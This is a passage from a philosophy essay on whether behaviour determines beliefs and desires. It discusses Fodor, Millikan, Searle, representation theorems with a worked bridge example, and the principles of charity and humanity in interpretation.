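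But the inner word needs interpreting too. A perverse interpreter could say that it means "eat well where I can learn of it, and swallow poison elsewhere". The word's causal links were all formed in situations she could observe, and in those situations the two meanings agree. Fodor had an answer to a simpler problem of this kind. If a fox at dusk sometimes triggers the inner word for rabbits, the word still means rabbit, because foxes trigger it only because rabbits do, and not the other way round. This rules out foxes but not rabbit stages, since whatever makes rabbits trigger the word makes rabbit stages trigger it too.

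Lewis's question about adding large numbers also arises for Fodor's inner language. Pautz, in *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?*, points out that nobody has dispositions involving numerals too long to compute with, in speech or in an inner language. Our use of an inner symbol therefore fits both addition and a function that differs from it only for such numbers. Fodor could borrow Lewis's answer that addition is the more natural function. But then naturalness would determine what the symbol means, and Lewis's interpreter could appeal to it without looking for inner sentences.

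On Fodor's theory, the two people who behave alike may have different beliefs. Pautz thinks the theory gets some cases wrong. He imagines a starving man, Karl, who has no language and is eating vanilla ice cream for the first time. For ten seconds, other sentences replace his inner sentences, so that his belief box contains "this tastes horribly bitter and disgusting" and his desire box contains a sentence about having this disgusting stuff in his mouth. The new sentences still combine to make him eat, and his behaviour and the taste in his mouth stay the same. Fodor's theory implies that during this time, for no reason, Karl falsely believes that the ice cream is disgusting and wants to eat something disgusting. Pautz finds it evident that Karl still believes it tastes good. A defender of Fodor could reply that beliefs can change unnoticed, but this is hard to accept when the belief is about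 the taste of something one is eating. So a difference in inner symbols does not by itself seem to make a difference in belief.

### What natural selection designed

A smoke alarm with a dead battery still has the purpose of detecting smoke. Millikan holds that inner states have purposes in the same sense, because natural selection favoured the mechanisms that produce them for doing certain things. A state can fail to serve its purpose, so she can explain how a belief can be false.

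Millikan argues in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* that Dennett's intentional stance depends on such a history. Suppose the marks on the visible corner of a sheet of paper match the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. We would expect the rest of the sheet to match the rest of the city only if we thought someone had drawn a map. Similarly, a creature's first few sensible actions give us reason to expect more of them only if something designed it to act sensibly. Millikan concludes that design explains why the creature behaves as it does, whereas Dennett's pattern only describes the behaviour.

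Her standard example is the frog. A frog flicks out its tongue when a small dark thing moves across its field of vision, and it will snap at a pellet as readily as at a fly. Its behaviour therefore does not tell us whether the signal from its eye means "fly" or "small dark moving thing". Millikan rules out "small dark moving thing" because being small and dark is not what made the flick of the tongue useful to the frog's ancestors. It was useful because it brought them food. But she grants that we could describe the benefit as a fly, as nutrition or as certain proteins, and that no principle tells us how abstract the description should be. The choice affects which snaps count as mistakes:

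| What the frog snaps at | If the signal means "small dark moving thing" | If it means "fly" | If it means "food" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | correct | correct | correct |
| A lead pellet | correct | mistake | mistake |
| A pellet of minced meat | correct | mistake | correct |

Selection history thus makes the frog's signal a mistake when the pellet is lead and leaves the case undecided when it is meat. Millikan calls this vagueness and says that it is "local, not holistic". The doubt about the frog's signal does not spread as it does in Quine's example, where a new translation of "gavagai" forces changes in the translation of other expressions.

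Millikan expects the same of people, because selection makes creatures rational by giving their parts definite jobs, just as it does with digestion. This is reasonable, but the belief that a bridge will open on Monday is very different from the frog's case, because no ancestor gained anything from beliefs about that bridge. Millikan therefore has to appeal to mechanisms whose job is to learn to keep track of people, things and kinds, and it is less clear that their jobs settle the content of every belief they help to form.

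She also allows that some thoughts have no definite content. If a man has always taken identical twins for one person, there may be no answer to which twin he is thinking of. She says a realist has to hold only that there is a definite fact about which states have definite contents. She can therefore agree with Dennett that nothing settles what some confused or self-deceived people believe.

On her view, then, two people with different brains could share a belief if their inner states have the same job, and two people with the same brain state could have different beliefs. Pautz uses this consequence against accounts that explain experience by function. He imagines that a certain brain state has the job of tracking blue in Harry's species and yellow in Sally's. Their baby, born without eyes, goes into that state and hallucinates a colour. The baby's ancestry supports blue and yellow equally,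 but Pautz thinks it incoherent to suppose that the colour the baby experiences is indeterminate. Indeterminacy would be less strange in a belief, so the case is a stronger objection to functional theories of experience than to Millikan's account of belief.

Dennett replies that to say what something is for is already to interpret it. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, describe a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. Its owners ship it to Panama, where the quarter-balboa, a coin struck from the same metal stock, fits it equally well. In the United States, accepting a balboa would have been a mistake, while in Panama, accepting an American quarter is one. Nothing inside the machine has changed. Only its users' intentions determine which coin it detects, and it is unclear when its job changed. Dennett thinks that we also read nature's purposes through the intentional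 stance, so they too leave interpreters some freedom.

Millikan replies that uncertainty about what selection favoured is uncertainty about a historical fact. She adds that nature has no beliefs. This is a strong reply, because an interpreter who ascribes different desires to a person can compensate by ascribing different beliefs, as with the woman who refused the bridge ticket, but cannot do the same with selection. While a trait is changing function, selection may favour it for both the old function and the new one, but she thinks such periods are too brief to matter. Dennett's objection therefore works only against the last step in the frog case, which narrows "food or fly" to one of the two.

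### What a speaker knows about her own words

In *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person* (1987), Searle treats Quine's conclusion as a reason to reject Quine's premises. Quine allows no thoughts or inner meanings between the stimulations that reach a speaker and the sounds she makes. Searle argues that if this were right, there would be no difference in his own case between meaning rabbit and meaning rabbit stage. But he knows there is a difference, so something other than behaviour must settle what he means. He adds that if the indeterminacy thesis were true, we could not understand it, because we would hear no difference between "rabbit" and "rabbit stage". On his view, two people could behave alike while one meant rabbit and the other rabbit stage, and each would know which she meant.

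*Objections to Quine and Davidson* (2020), a course handout, replies that the two expressions can differ in English even if no fact settles which of them translates "gavagai". This is not enough to answer Quine, who also applied indeterminacy to English. Hossein Khani, in *Quine and First-Person Authority*, quotes Quine's argument that translating English into the foreign language with one manual and back with another can produce a perverse translation of English into English.

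Gregory, in *Indeterminacy and the Data of Introspection*, has a better reply. A behaviourist can accept that "rabbit" and "rabbit stage" play different parts within a language. English speakers agree, for instance, that they saw the same rabbit at dawn and at dusk, but not that they saw the same rabbit stage. Gregory thinks Searle's introspection reveals only a habit of taking his mother tongue at face value. This explains how we can understand Quine's thesis without assuming it is false, but it does not show that knowing what one means is nothing more than this habit.

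Gregory points out that Searle never says what the further knowledge consists in. If the speaker puts it into words, such as "I mean whole rabbits", those words are open to the same rival translations. If it is not in words, we need to know how it picks out rabbits. Searle's appeal to the first person is more convincing about beliefs and desires. The woman who refused the ticket seems to know whether she doubted the bridge or was being loyal to the ferry, and this does not depend on any theory about what her words refer to.

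### What thinking is like

Some philosophers fill the gap in Searle's account with consciousness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality*, they give the way mental states feel the central role in explaining what our thoughts are about. George Graham, Terence Horgan and John Tienson claim that thinking "Lo, a rabbit" feels different from thinking "Lo, a collection of undetached rabbit parts", and that the feeling settles which thought it is. Horgan and Tienson also point to the sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring". We can hear it as a remark about guests or about paying visits, and the two experiences differ even if the sound is the same.

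Pautz, who also puts consciousness first, doubts that a special feeling of thinking settles what we think. Its defenders argue that it must, because no physical facts can. But they have not shown that every physical account fails, and they largely ignore the possibility Pautz prefers, that ordinary sensory experience settles it. He holds that experiences of colours, shapes and tastes have definite contents, and uses ideas from Lewis to explain how these help to fix what a person believes and wants.

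His two people who behave alike will therefore have broadly the same beliefs and desires if their experiences are also alike, however different their inner symbols are. If their experiences differ, some of their beliefs will too. For example, two people might have senses that respond to the same chemicals but process the signals so differently that one smells something sweet where the other smells something foul.

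Sensory experience leaves some readings open, since a rabbit and a rabbit stage look the same. White, in *Attention, Gestalt Principles, and the Determinacy of Perceptual Content*, complains that claims to have solved such problems have been "largely programmatic". He appeals instead to attention and the principles by which we see separate parts as one whole. That might explain why someone looking at a rabbit sees a single animal and not a collection of parts, but it doesn't help rule out rabbit stages. *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality* raises a more basic objection, that many of the states we need to explain are unconscious. When the ticket buyer is asleep, she still believes there is a river under the bridge. Pautz can meet this objection more easily than Graham, Horgan and Tienson, because he also counts the experiences a person could have and the way her states work together.

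Realists also disagree about which facts settle what someone believes and desires. Pautz imagines a brain that forms by accident in empty space and goes through exactly the states that Karl's brain does. He thinks it would share many of Karl's beliefs, nearly all of them false. By Millikan's standard, its states have no functions and so no contents, because it has no history of selection. The philosopher David Papineau considers a related case, a brain in a vat whose experiences come from a computer. In *Responses to Mendelovici, Pautz, and Byrne*, he agrees that such a brain is mistaken about something, but doubts that what its experience is like can explain why.

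### What findings about the brain could settle

Finding that two people's brains work differently would not help the realist much. Quine expected such differences, as Gregory notes, and compared people who share a language to bushes trimmed into identical elephants, with different twigs inside. The realist has to show that a difference in how people's brains work is a difference in what they believe or want.

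A more useful discovery would be that beliefs and desires are separate, reusable causes. Suppose neuroscientists found one state in the ticket buyer's brain that changed with news about the bridge and affected her bets, travel plans and conversation, and another that changed with the fortunes of the ferry and mainly affected her loyalties. If the first state was the same as in people who plainly doubted that a bridge would open, this would be strong evidence that she was a doubter, even if her prices for both tickets also fitted the loyalist. Dennett would say that we interpret parts of the brain by the same principles as whole people. But he also compares such findings to confirming a company's motives by learning what its staff intended, so he could accept them as evidence. If the brain instead worked like an enormous table of responses, Fodor would be wrong, but Dennett's account of belief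 would be unaffected.

Some questions would stay open however much we learned about the brain. A cell that fires whenever a rabbit appears also fires whenever a rabbit stage appears. Detailed recordings from the frog's eye show what triggers the signal, but for Millikan the meaning depends on how such signals helped earlier frogs, so a study of what those frogs ate would tell us more. Pautz says decades of research show that processing in the brain, not the properties of things outside, determines which pains, smells and colours we experience. If he is right, that counts against theories that explain experience by what the senses have the function of tracking, but it does not show that experience determines what a person believes about a bridge.

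Brain scans could not replace the first-person knowledge that Searle relies on either. To discover which brain states go with meaning "rabbit" and which with meaning "rabbit stage", researchers would have to ask people what they meant and trust their answers.

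## Do a person's choices determine her beliefs and desires?

Realists look for facts beyond behaviour because they think the same behaviour fits several accounts of what a person believes and wants. Decision theory seems to offer a proof that behaviour is enough. A representation theorem shows that if a person's preferences obey certain rules, we can describe her as maximising expected utility. Ramsey pioneered such theorems, and the statistician Leonard Savage proved the best-known one in 1954. In both theorems, only one set of credences fits her preferences, and her utilities are fixed except for their scale. An interpreter who knew all her preferences could calculate, for example, how likely she thinks it is that a bridge will open.

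Hattiangadi and Stefánsson explain in *Radical interpretation and decision theory* why representation theorems appealed to Davidson and Lewis. An account of what makes it true that someone has a belief must start from facts that do not include beliefs, or it will be circular. It must also yield a single interpretation, or those facts will not settle what she believes. A representation theorem seems to meet both requirements, because it starts from preferences, which show in behaviour, and yields a single set of credences. In a letter that Elliott quotes, Lewis says that he and Davidson both drew on the project of recovering credences and utilities from choices between gambles.

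Davidson used a theorem that Ethan Bolker had proved for Jeffrey's decision theory, in which a person ranks propositions by how welcome their truth would be. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson hold that Lewis relied on the same theorem, but Elliott disputes this. Bolker's theorem requires less of a person's preferences than Savage's does, but it also determines less about her beliefs and desires.

### One ranking, two sets of credences

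Suppose Karla is waiting for a new bridge. It may open on time (X), open late (Y) or collapse during testing (Z). On one interpretation, her credences in these outcomes are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and their utilities are 1, −0.2 and −3. One of the three is certain to happen, so hearing that one of them will happen would tell her nothing. The utility of this proposition is 0.4 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.

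Now pick a number c and replace every credence p and utility u by

p′ = p(1 + cu) and u′ = u / (1 + cu).

The product of credence and utility stays the same, because the factor 1 + cu cancels. The new credences add up to 1, because the change adds c times the sum of the products, and that sum is 0. With c = 0.3, Karla's credences become 0.52, 0.47 and 0.01, and her utilities become about 0.77, −0.21 and −30. We can call the new interpretation optimistic and the original one pessimistic.

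Karla can rank seven pieces of news about the bridge. In Jeffrey's theory, the utility of a combination such as "on time or late" is the average of the utilities of its parts, weighted by their probabilities.

| News, from most to least welcome | Pessimist: credence | Pessimist: utility | Optimist: credence | Optimist: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time (X) | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| On time or late (X or Y) | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
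| On time or collapse (X or Z) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Any of the three | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Late (Y) | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.47 | −0.21 |
| Late or collapse (Y or Z) | 0.60 | −0.67 | 0.48 | −0.83 |
| Collapse (Z) | 0.10 | −3.00 | 0.01 | −30.00 |

Both interpretations rank the news in the same order. This happens for any c that keeps 1 + cu positive, because u / (1 + cu) then rises whenever u does. But the pessimist thinks the bridge is more likely to be late than on time, and the optimist thinks the reverse. The optimist also thinks a collapse is a tenth as likely as the pessimist does, and minds it ten times as much.

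A ranking of more than seven items would exclude many other rivals. Bolker's theorem concerns the longest possible ranking, in which every proposition divides into more specific ones without end and the person ranks them all. Even that ranking does not determine c.

News about the bridge doesn't help the interpreter either. Suppose engineers rule out a collapse. The pessimist's credences in "on time" and "late" become 44 and 56 per cent, and the optimist's become 53 and 47 per cent. They still rank everything alike but disagree about which is likelier. In Jeffrey's theory, evidence removes possibilities without changing how much the person values the remaining ones, so the two rankings will match whatever Karla learns. An interpreter could tell the ferry loyalist from the doubter by watching how their prices changed with the news, but she can't tell the pessimist from the optimist that way.

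The result also undermines Davidson's calculation of Kurt's credence in "Die Sonne scheint", which came out at one quarter given utilities of 3 for the sentence and −1 for its negation. With c = 0.5, the utilities become 1.2 and −2, and the credence becomes 0.625. If nothing Kurt can contemplate had a utility of −2 or worse on the original scale, his preferences fit both assignments of credences and utilities, so they do not show whether he thinks the sun is probably shining.

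This matters for Davidson because charity is supposed to apply to the sentences that Kurt holds true. Suppose he holds a sentence true when his credence in it is above one half. Then he holds "Die Sonne scheint" true on one interpretation and not on the other, so the interpreter doesn't know which sentences to interpret as true. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson add that there may be no fixed threshold. A man can be almost certain that his lottery ticket will lose without holding true that it will lose, yet hold true, on weaker grounds, that he won't buy a house in the Bahamas next year.

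### How much stays open

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson claim that a ranking of this kind never determines which of two propositions Karla thinks likelier, unless she is almost certain that both are false or almost neutral about them. This is too strong, because the factor 1 + cu depends only on a proposition's utility. If two propositions are equally welcome to her, the factor changes her credence in both by the same proportion, and their order stays the same. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's own example compares "It will snow in London and I will have a successful career" with the same sentence about Copenhagen. If Karla cares about her career and not about where it snows, her preferences determine which she thinks likelier. The interpreter can ask how she ranks "either this or some terrible news" for each sentence. She will prefer the disjunction that contains the likelier sentence, because the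 terrible news is less probable given that disjunction.

Extreme outcomes also limit c, since 1 + cu must stay positive for everything Karla can rank. In the table, the worst utility is −3 and the best is 1, so c must lie between −1 and one third. "On time" becomes likelier than "late" once c passes 0.2. Suppose a collapse could be partial, with a utility of −2, or total, with a utility of −5, and Karla thinks a partial collapse is twice as likely as a total one. The average is still −3, but c must now be below 0.2, so Karla thinks "late" is likelier than "on time" on every interpretation that fits.

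If there were no limit to how good or how bad things could be for Karla, c would have to be 0 and her credences would be unique. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that anyone's desires are like this, and see no reason why a person would need such desires to have beliefs. Unlimited utilities also lead to the St Petersburg paradox, which involves a game where a coin is tossed until it lands heads and the utility of the prize doubles with every toss. The game has infinite expected utility, so a person should give up any prize of finite utility, however large, for one chance to play.

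### Three ways to get unique credences

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that every existing theorem leaves a person's credences undetermined, imposes conditions that real people's preferences don't satisfy, or requires information that a radical interpreter cannot get. They consider three attempts to fill or avoid the gap in Bolker's theorem.

Savage avoids it by requiring a person to have preferences among all possible acts, where an act is any rule that assigns a consequence to each possible state of the world. These acts include ones that bring the same consequence whatever happens. Karla would need a preference about an act that lets her drive home across the new bridge even if it has collapsed. Nobody could offer her that choice, and she may have no view about it.

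Later work by Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu needs only two of these constant acts. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that even this is too much for anyone who thinks a meteorite might wipe out humanity, since some act would have to bring her the same consequence whether or not that happened. Elliott (2021) points out in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation* that how unrealistic Savage's own requirement is depends on how many things a person cares about. If only two or three differences matter to her, there may well be acts that guarantee each of them. But most people care about far more, so Savage's theorem doesn't cover them.

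The philosopher James Joyce adds a second ranking, which orders propositions by how confident the person is in each. If we know that Karla thinks "late" is more likely than "on time", we can exclude every c above 0.2, and a complete ranking of this kind leaves only one c. But the interpreter was supposed to discover how confident Karla is, and on Joyce's account her preferences don't show this.

Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals, which do make the credences unique. For example, someone might prefer the news that if dinner is chicken there will be white wine to the news that if dinner is beef there will be beer. We can offer a guest chicken with white wine or beef with beer, but it is hard to see what choice of meal would reveal which conditional he would rather be true. Davidson's interpreter might ask a speaker which of the two sentences he would prefer to be true, but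 that requires knowing which of his words means "if". Davidson's test for "not both" can't identify that word, because it finds only connectives that depend on truth and falsity alone, and Bradley's "if" is not one of them.

### When money matters more in some outcomes

Even the unique credences that Savage's theorem gives may be wrong, because the theorem assumes that a consequence is worth the same to a person whatever state of the world brings it about. Suppose Karla will pay up to 40 for a ticket that pays 100 if a bridge opens on time, and up to 60 for the opposite ticket. If money is worth the same to her either way, her credence that the bridge will open on time is 0.4. But perhaps she will have to pay tolls once it opens, so money will be worth twice as much to her if it opens on time. Her credence is then 0.25. At a price of 40 she would gain 60 or lose 40, and 0.25 × 2 × 60 equals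 0.75 × 40, so she is indifferent. The same calculation gives 60 for the opposite ticket.

Karla's response to new evidence won't show which interpretation is right. Suppose she reads an engineers' report that is four times as likely if the bridge is on schedule as if it is not. Her credence rises from 0.40 to 0.73 on the simple interpretation and from 0.25 to 0.57 on the other, but on both she will now pay about 73 for the first ticket. An interpreter who knew about the tolls would allow for them, but knowing what a toll means to Karla already requires knowing something about her desires.

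Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that we can describe a cash machine as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic, but this doesn't make it one. Similarly, finding credences that fit a person's preferences does not show that she has them. Suppose a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to endanger Irene Adler and knows how to do it, yet he prefers the course that keeps her safe. A representation theorem would still assign him his old beliefs and desires.

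Davidson would deny that Holmes could have Moriarty's beliefs, since nothing Holmes would do supports ascribing them to him. Lewis can allow it, because he identifies a belief by the effects a brain state usually has in people generally, not by its effects in Holmes. So the case counts against defining a person's beliefs by her own choices, which Lewis did not do. Meacham and Weisberg also argue that beliefs affect much besides preference, and that emotions can interfere with their effect on action. For example, many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would rather leave the room than brush one off the desk.

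### What charity can add

In reply to the trilemma, Elliott argues that Lewis never needed a theorem. Jeffrey's theory requires only that some credences and utilities make sense of a person's preferences. The requirement that she rank infinitely many propositions comes from Bolker's proof that her preferences nearly settle those credences and utilities. An interpreter who doesn't expect preferences to settle them doesn't need that requirement. Lewis's argument about perverse interpretations, such as the one on which a charity donor hopes to poison children, shows that he didn't expect preferences to settle them.

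Elliott argues further that choices do not even reveal preferences. A cyclist sees another rider coming towards him in his lane. He would most like to change lanes, next to carry on and let the other rider go round him, and least of all to stop. Asking what he would do if he couldn't change lanes may not show how he ranks the last two options, because he would have to learn that he couldn't, and he might then suppose that the other rider couldn't either. In that case he would stop, although he prefers carrying on. An interpreter who wanted a complete ranking would need to imagine many such restrictions, most of them far stranger, and each could change the person's beliefs.

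So Elliott agrees with Hattiangadi and Stefánsson that a person's choices don't determine her beliefs and desires, but he thinks Lewis's theory survives because charity narrows down the possibilities. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that an interpreter can't apply charity without first knowing how Karla understands her evidence and what she believed before she had any. Elliott answers that the interpreter doesn't have to settle anything first, because Karla's experiences, beliefs, desires and options constrain one another. The interpreter looks for the combination that works best as a whole, as in solving simultaneous equations.

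This answer seems right, and the bridge example shows how much it achieves. If Karla has read a report that puts the risk of collapse at one in a hundred, the optimistic interpretation makes better sense of her credences. It may make better sense of her desires too. On the pessimistic interpretation, a collapse is only three times as bad for her as an opening on time is good, which is odd if people would die in it. On the optimistic one, it is about 39 times as bad. But if she remarks that the bridge will probably be late, then on the optimistic interpretation she is saying something she doesn't believe, with no obvious reason to mislead anyone. Lewis's principles about language count against that interpretation.

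Charity does not make the credences precise. With c = 0.28 instead of 0.3, Karla thinks the risk of collapse is 1.6 per cent instead of 1 per cent, and no standard of reasonableness favours either value. Lewis can accept this, since he thought exact numbers were an idealisation. The case is more troubling if Karla has seen little evidence and says nothing, so that both interpretations are reasonable. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson assume that there may still be a fact about which outcome she thinks likelier, and that an interpreter who cannot find it has failed. Lewis would have to say that there is no such fact. That is easier to accept if she has hardly thought about the bridge than if she has privately made up her mind.

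This answer is harder for Davidson to give, because in his late method the interpreter works out credences before knowing what any sentence means. His best course is probably to return to his evidence from the 1970s and let the interpreter detect how strongly Kurt holds each sentence true, as well as which sentences Kurt would prefer to be true. This would give Davidson the information that Joyce adds, and it would add little to his assumptions, since he already assumes that an interpreter can detect one attitude to sentences she doesn't yet understand. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson find even that assumption puzzling, because a person might pick one sentence over another because he believes it and not because he wants it to be true.

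Whichever theory we prefer, the choice between the two accounts of Karla now depends largely on what we count as reasonable. An interpreter who expects her to be right about bridges will conclude that she thinks a collapse is very unlikely, but one who knows that her neighbours exaggerate such risks after a nearby accident may conclude that she exaggerates them too.

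## Charity or humanity: should an interpreter expect truth or familiar mistakes?

Richard Grandy argued that an interpreter should expect people to make familiar mistakes, as Karla's neighbours do when they exaggerate the risk of a collapse. In *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973) he proposed the principle of humanity, under which an interpreter should ascribe the beliefs and desires, mistakes included, that people like us would have in the other person's place.

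*Knowledge and Content* (Siantonas, 2023) traces the principle of humanity to Grandy's view of what translation is for. We translate people's words to find out what they believe and want, so that we can predict what they will do. Our best model of how beliefs and desires lead to action is ourselves, so a translation that makes someone's attitudes too bizarre to follow is useless, even if it fits everything he has said so far. Siantonas imagines a man whose words seem to mean that he wants to dance with an abacus and believes that this will halve Leeds United's shots on goal. We could not even guess whether he wants Leeds to win.

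### The man with the martini

Paul arrives at a party, sees a man drinking a martini and says "The man with a martini is a philosopher". The man is not a philosopher, but a philosopher is drinking a martini in the garden, where Paul can't see him. An interpreter who tried to make as many of Paul's statements true as possible would take him to be talking about the man in the garden. Grandy thinks this is plainly wrong. In Paul's place we would have no beliefs about anyone in the garden, but we might easily mistake the man in front of us for a philosopher. So Paul has an understandable false belief about the man he can see. Grandy adds that belief depends on causal connections, and nothing connects Paul to the man in the garden.

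Few philosophers held the crude rule that this example is meant to refute. Siantonas doubts that Quine did, and Davidson was already writing in 1973 about optimising agreement rather than maximising it, and about how likely different kinds of mistake are. A defender of the rule could also reply that Paul has other beliefs. Paul presumably thinks that the man is standing in front of him and is wearing a grey jacket, and these beliefs would be false of the man in the garden. Once we count them, the rule may pick the right man.

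*Interpretation and Knowledge Maximization* (McGlynn 2012) describes an example by Timothy Williamson that blocks this reply. Emanuel wrongly thinks that he can read people's lives in their faces. He looks at a stranger, Celia, and forms a long list of beliefs about her character and history. All of them are false of Celia but, by chance, true of Elsie, whom Emanuel has never seen or heard of. He has only a few true beliefs about Celia, such as that she is standing in front of him. If we choose the interpretation that makes the most of his beliefs true, his word "she" refers to Elsie. Yet he is obviously thinking about Celia.

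Williamson (2004), in *Philosophical 'intuitions' and scepticism about judgement*, argues that an interpreter should maximise knowledge instead of truth. Emanuel's beliefs would be true of Elsie only by luck, so none of them would be knowledge. But he does know that Celia is standing in front of him, because he can see her. Williamson thinks this rule also improves on the causal account, which requires the right kind of connection without saying what that is. On his view, it is the kind through which we get knowledge.

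McGlynn agrees that causal connections matter but doubts that knowledge explains why. Suppose Emanuel is looking at Celia's reflection in a mirror without realising it. He falsely judges that she is standing in front of him and makes no other judgement of that sort. He then gains no knowledge whether we take him to be thinking about Celia or Elsie, so Williamson's rule does not favour Celia, although he still seems to be thinking about her. Williamson could say that anyone who sees a reflection learns something from it, perhaps that the woman has dark hair. That is true of nearly every real case, but a rule about what makes a thought refer to someone should not need this extra knowledge. Siantonas proposes a variant that handles the mirror case better, favouring the interpretation that gives a person the habits of thought best suited to gaining knowledge, even if they fail on a particular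 occasion. Forming beliefs about the people we see is such a habit, even though the mirror misleads Emanuel here.

### Rules of interpretation as priors

We can compare these rules by treating each as a way of assigning priors. The prior of an interpretation is the probability an interpreter gives it before seeing how the person behaves. Lewis came close to this idea when, according to Elliott, he described the principles of humanity as "a priori – albeit defeasible – presumptions" about what people believe and desire.

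| Rule | What raises an interpretation's prior | Whom Paul is talking about |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise truth | more of the person's beliefs are true | the man in the garden, if we consider only this remark |
| Maximise coherence | fewer of the person's beliefs conflict | either man |
| Humanity | people like us would more probably have these attitudes in that place | the man in view |
| Maximise knowledge | more of the person's beliefs are knowledge | the man in view, given what Paul can see of him |

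Coherence alone rules out little, since the perverse interpretation of Lewis's charity donor was coherent. The rules about truth and knowledge also seem to require us to count beliefs. Dresner (2011), in *The Principle of Charity and Intercultural Communication*, reports Steve Fuller's objection that nobody can do this. It is unclear, for instance, whether someone who believes there are three cups on the table has one belief about them or several. Davidson answered that interpreters can make charitable decisions in particular cases without counting. Humanity avoids the problem because it requires interpreters to judge how probable a set of attitudes is, not how many of them are true.

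Bayes' rule tells the interpreter how to revise these probabilities. For two interpretations I₁ and I₂ and some behaviour B,

P(I₁ | B) / P(I₂ | B) = [P(I₁) / P(I₂)] × [P(B | I₁) / P(B | I₂)].

The left side is the odds between the interpretations after the interpreter has seen the behaviour. The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, and the second measures how much better one interpretation predicted the behaviour than the other. If both predicted it equally well, the second ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

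Karla's choices fitted both the pessimistic interpretation, on which she puts the risk of a collapse at 10 per cent, and the optimistic one, on which she puts it at 1 per cent. Suppose the engineers' report gives the risk as 1 per cent. An interpreter who expects Karla to be right might give the pessimistic interpretation a prior of 0.1, while one who knows how Karla's neighbours talk about bridges might give it 0.7. Suppose Karla then starts to talk about the risk, and each remark is twice as likely on the pessimistic interpretation as on the optimistic one.

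| Interpreter | Prior that Karla is the pessimist | After a thousand choices | After ten remarks as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects truth | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.991 |
| Expects familiar mistakes | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.9996 |

The choices never bring the two interpreters closer to agreement, but ten remarks bring them to almost complete agreement, because together the remarks contribute a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. So a difference in priors lasts only where the rival interpretations predict the same behaviour.

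An interpreter who expects truth and one who expects familiar mistakes can keep disagreeing even when the person talks. Siantonas describes an example of Colin McGinn's in which electrodes feed experiences to a brain in a vat, and a device turns its activity into speech. The brain says "There is a round red thing before me" whenever an electrode sends it a certain voltage. McGinn thinks that Davidson's method would interpret the sentence as a true report of the voltage. McGinn's own rule is to interpret people as trusting their experience, and on this rule the brain falsely believes that it sees something round and red. Humanity gives the same result, since we would believe this too in the brain's place. The brain will say the same things on either interpretation, so its speech can never settle the disagreement. McGinn's interpretation is more plausible, because an identical brain in an ordinary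 head would believe that it saw something red, and it is hard to accept that its twin in the vat has beliefs about electricity.

### Stich: must a mind resemble ours?

Humanity leaves plenty of room for error, and Stich, in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, notes that writers from Bacon to Freud thought human reason often fails. But his book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983) presents a difficulty for any such view. Stich holds that when we say someone believes something, we are comparing her state of mind with the one we would be in if we sincerely said the same words. His example is Mrs T, an old woman who has lost much of her memory. She says that President McKinley was assassinated, but can't say whether McKinley is dead or what an assassination is. We hesitate to say that she believes he was assassinated, because she has so few of the related beliefs that we have.

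If that is how ascription works, whether someone has a particular belief depends partly on who is judging. A creature that thought too differently from us would have no beliefs by our standards, and we might have none by its standards. Stich first concluded that a science of the mind should do without such ascriptions, but thirteen years later he thought the question was still open.

One reply is that many ordinary words work this way without losing objectivity. We call a mushroom poisonous because of what it does to creatures like us. Slugs can eat some of the mushrooms that kill people, but it is still a fact that those mushrooms are poisonous. Lewis could similarly say that "belief" is our word for states that play a certain role in human life. This answers the charge that ascriptions are arbitrary, but it does not explain why we should care so much whether a creature has beliefs in our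 sense, as we do when we ask whether it can be wronged or deceived.

McGinn suggests a better reply. He says that we could not interpret someone who systematically distrusts her own experience, but not that such a person is impossible. If we follow him, resemblance to us limits whom we can understand, not who has a mind. Grandy can easily accept this because he wanted a method of translation and prediction. Lewis would find it harder to accept because his principles are supposed to define what beliefs are. Dennett needs neither reply. He would credit a very strange creature with beliefs if treating it as rational predicted its behavior, as it did with the chess player made of dots.

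### Piper: a principle that fits everything explains nothing

Adrian Piper presents Lewis with a dilemma in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*. If his principles have definite content, they are false of many people. Neurosis, weakness of will and impulsive behaviour count against the claim that people generally act so as to satisfy their desires. If we weaken the principles until they fit everyone, any movement Karl makes will confirm them trivially, because we can always invent a desire that it efficiently satisfies.

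Elliott's account of Lewis offers an answer to the first half of this dilemma. Lewis thought common sense predicts only "a modicum of rationality", so a few neurotic acts do not refute it. But he never said how much rationality is enough, and the less he requires, the closer he comes to the second half of the dilemma.

Bayes' rule gives a better answer to that half. Suppose Karl makes five choices, each from ten options. An interpreter who will invent a new desire to suit any choice has no reason to expect one option over another, so her interpretation gives the five choices a combined probability of 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Another interpreter ascribes one lasting desire that gives each of Karl's actual choices a probability of 0.6. The combined probability is then 0.6⁵, about 0.078, which is nearly 8,000 times as high. Karl's choices therefore support an interpretation that made specific,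 correct predictions far more strongly than one that could accommodate anything. Piper is correct that merely claiming that some beliefs and desires fit Karl's behaviour explains nothing. Particular beliefs and desires can explain it, but they have to keep fitting as he acts.

### Whose values count?

Piper also doubts that people share the basic values that Lewis's charity requires. She thinks that even neighbouring voting districts may not share them, and that the principle works mainly in small communities where nobody has to avoid talking about politics, religion or sex. She says that assuming Karl is really like us apart from his history and circumstances is a kind of "cultural appropriation" that hides the differences we most need to understand. Dresner reports that several critics have accused charity of intellectual imperialism on similar grounds.

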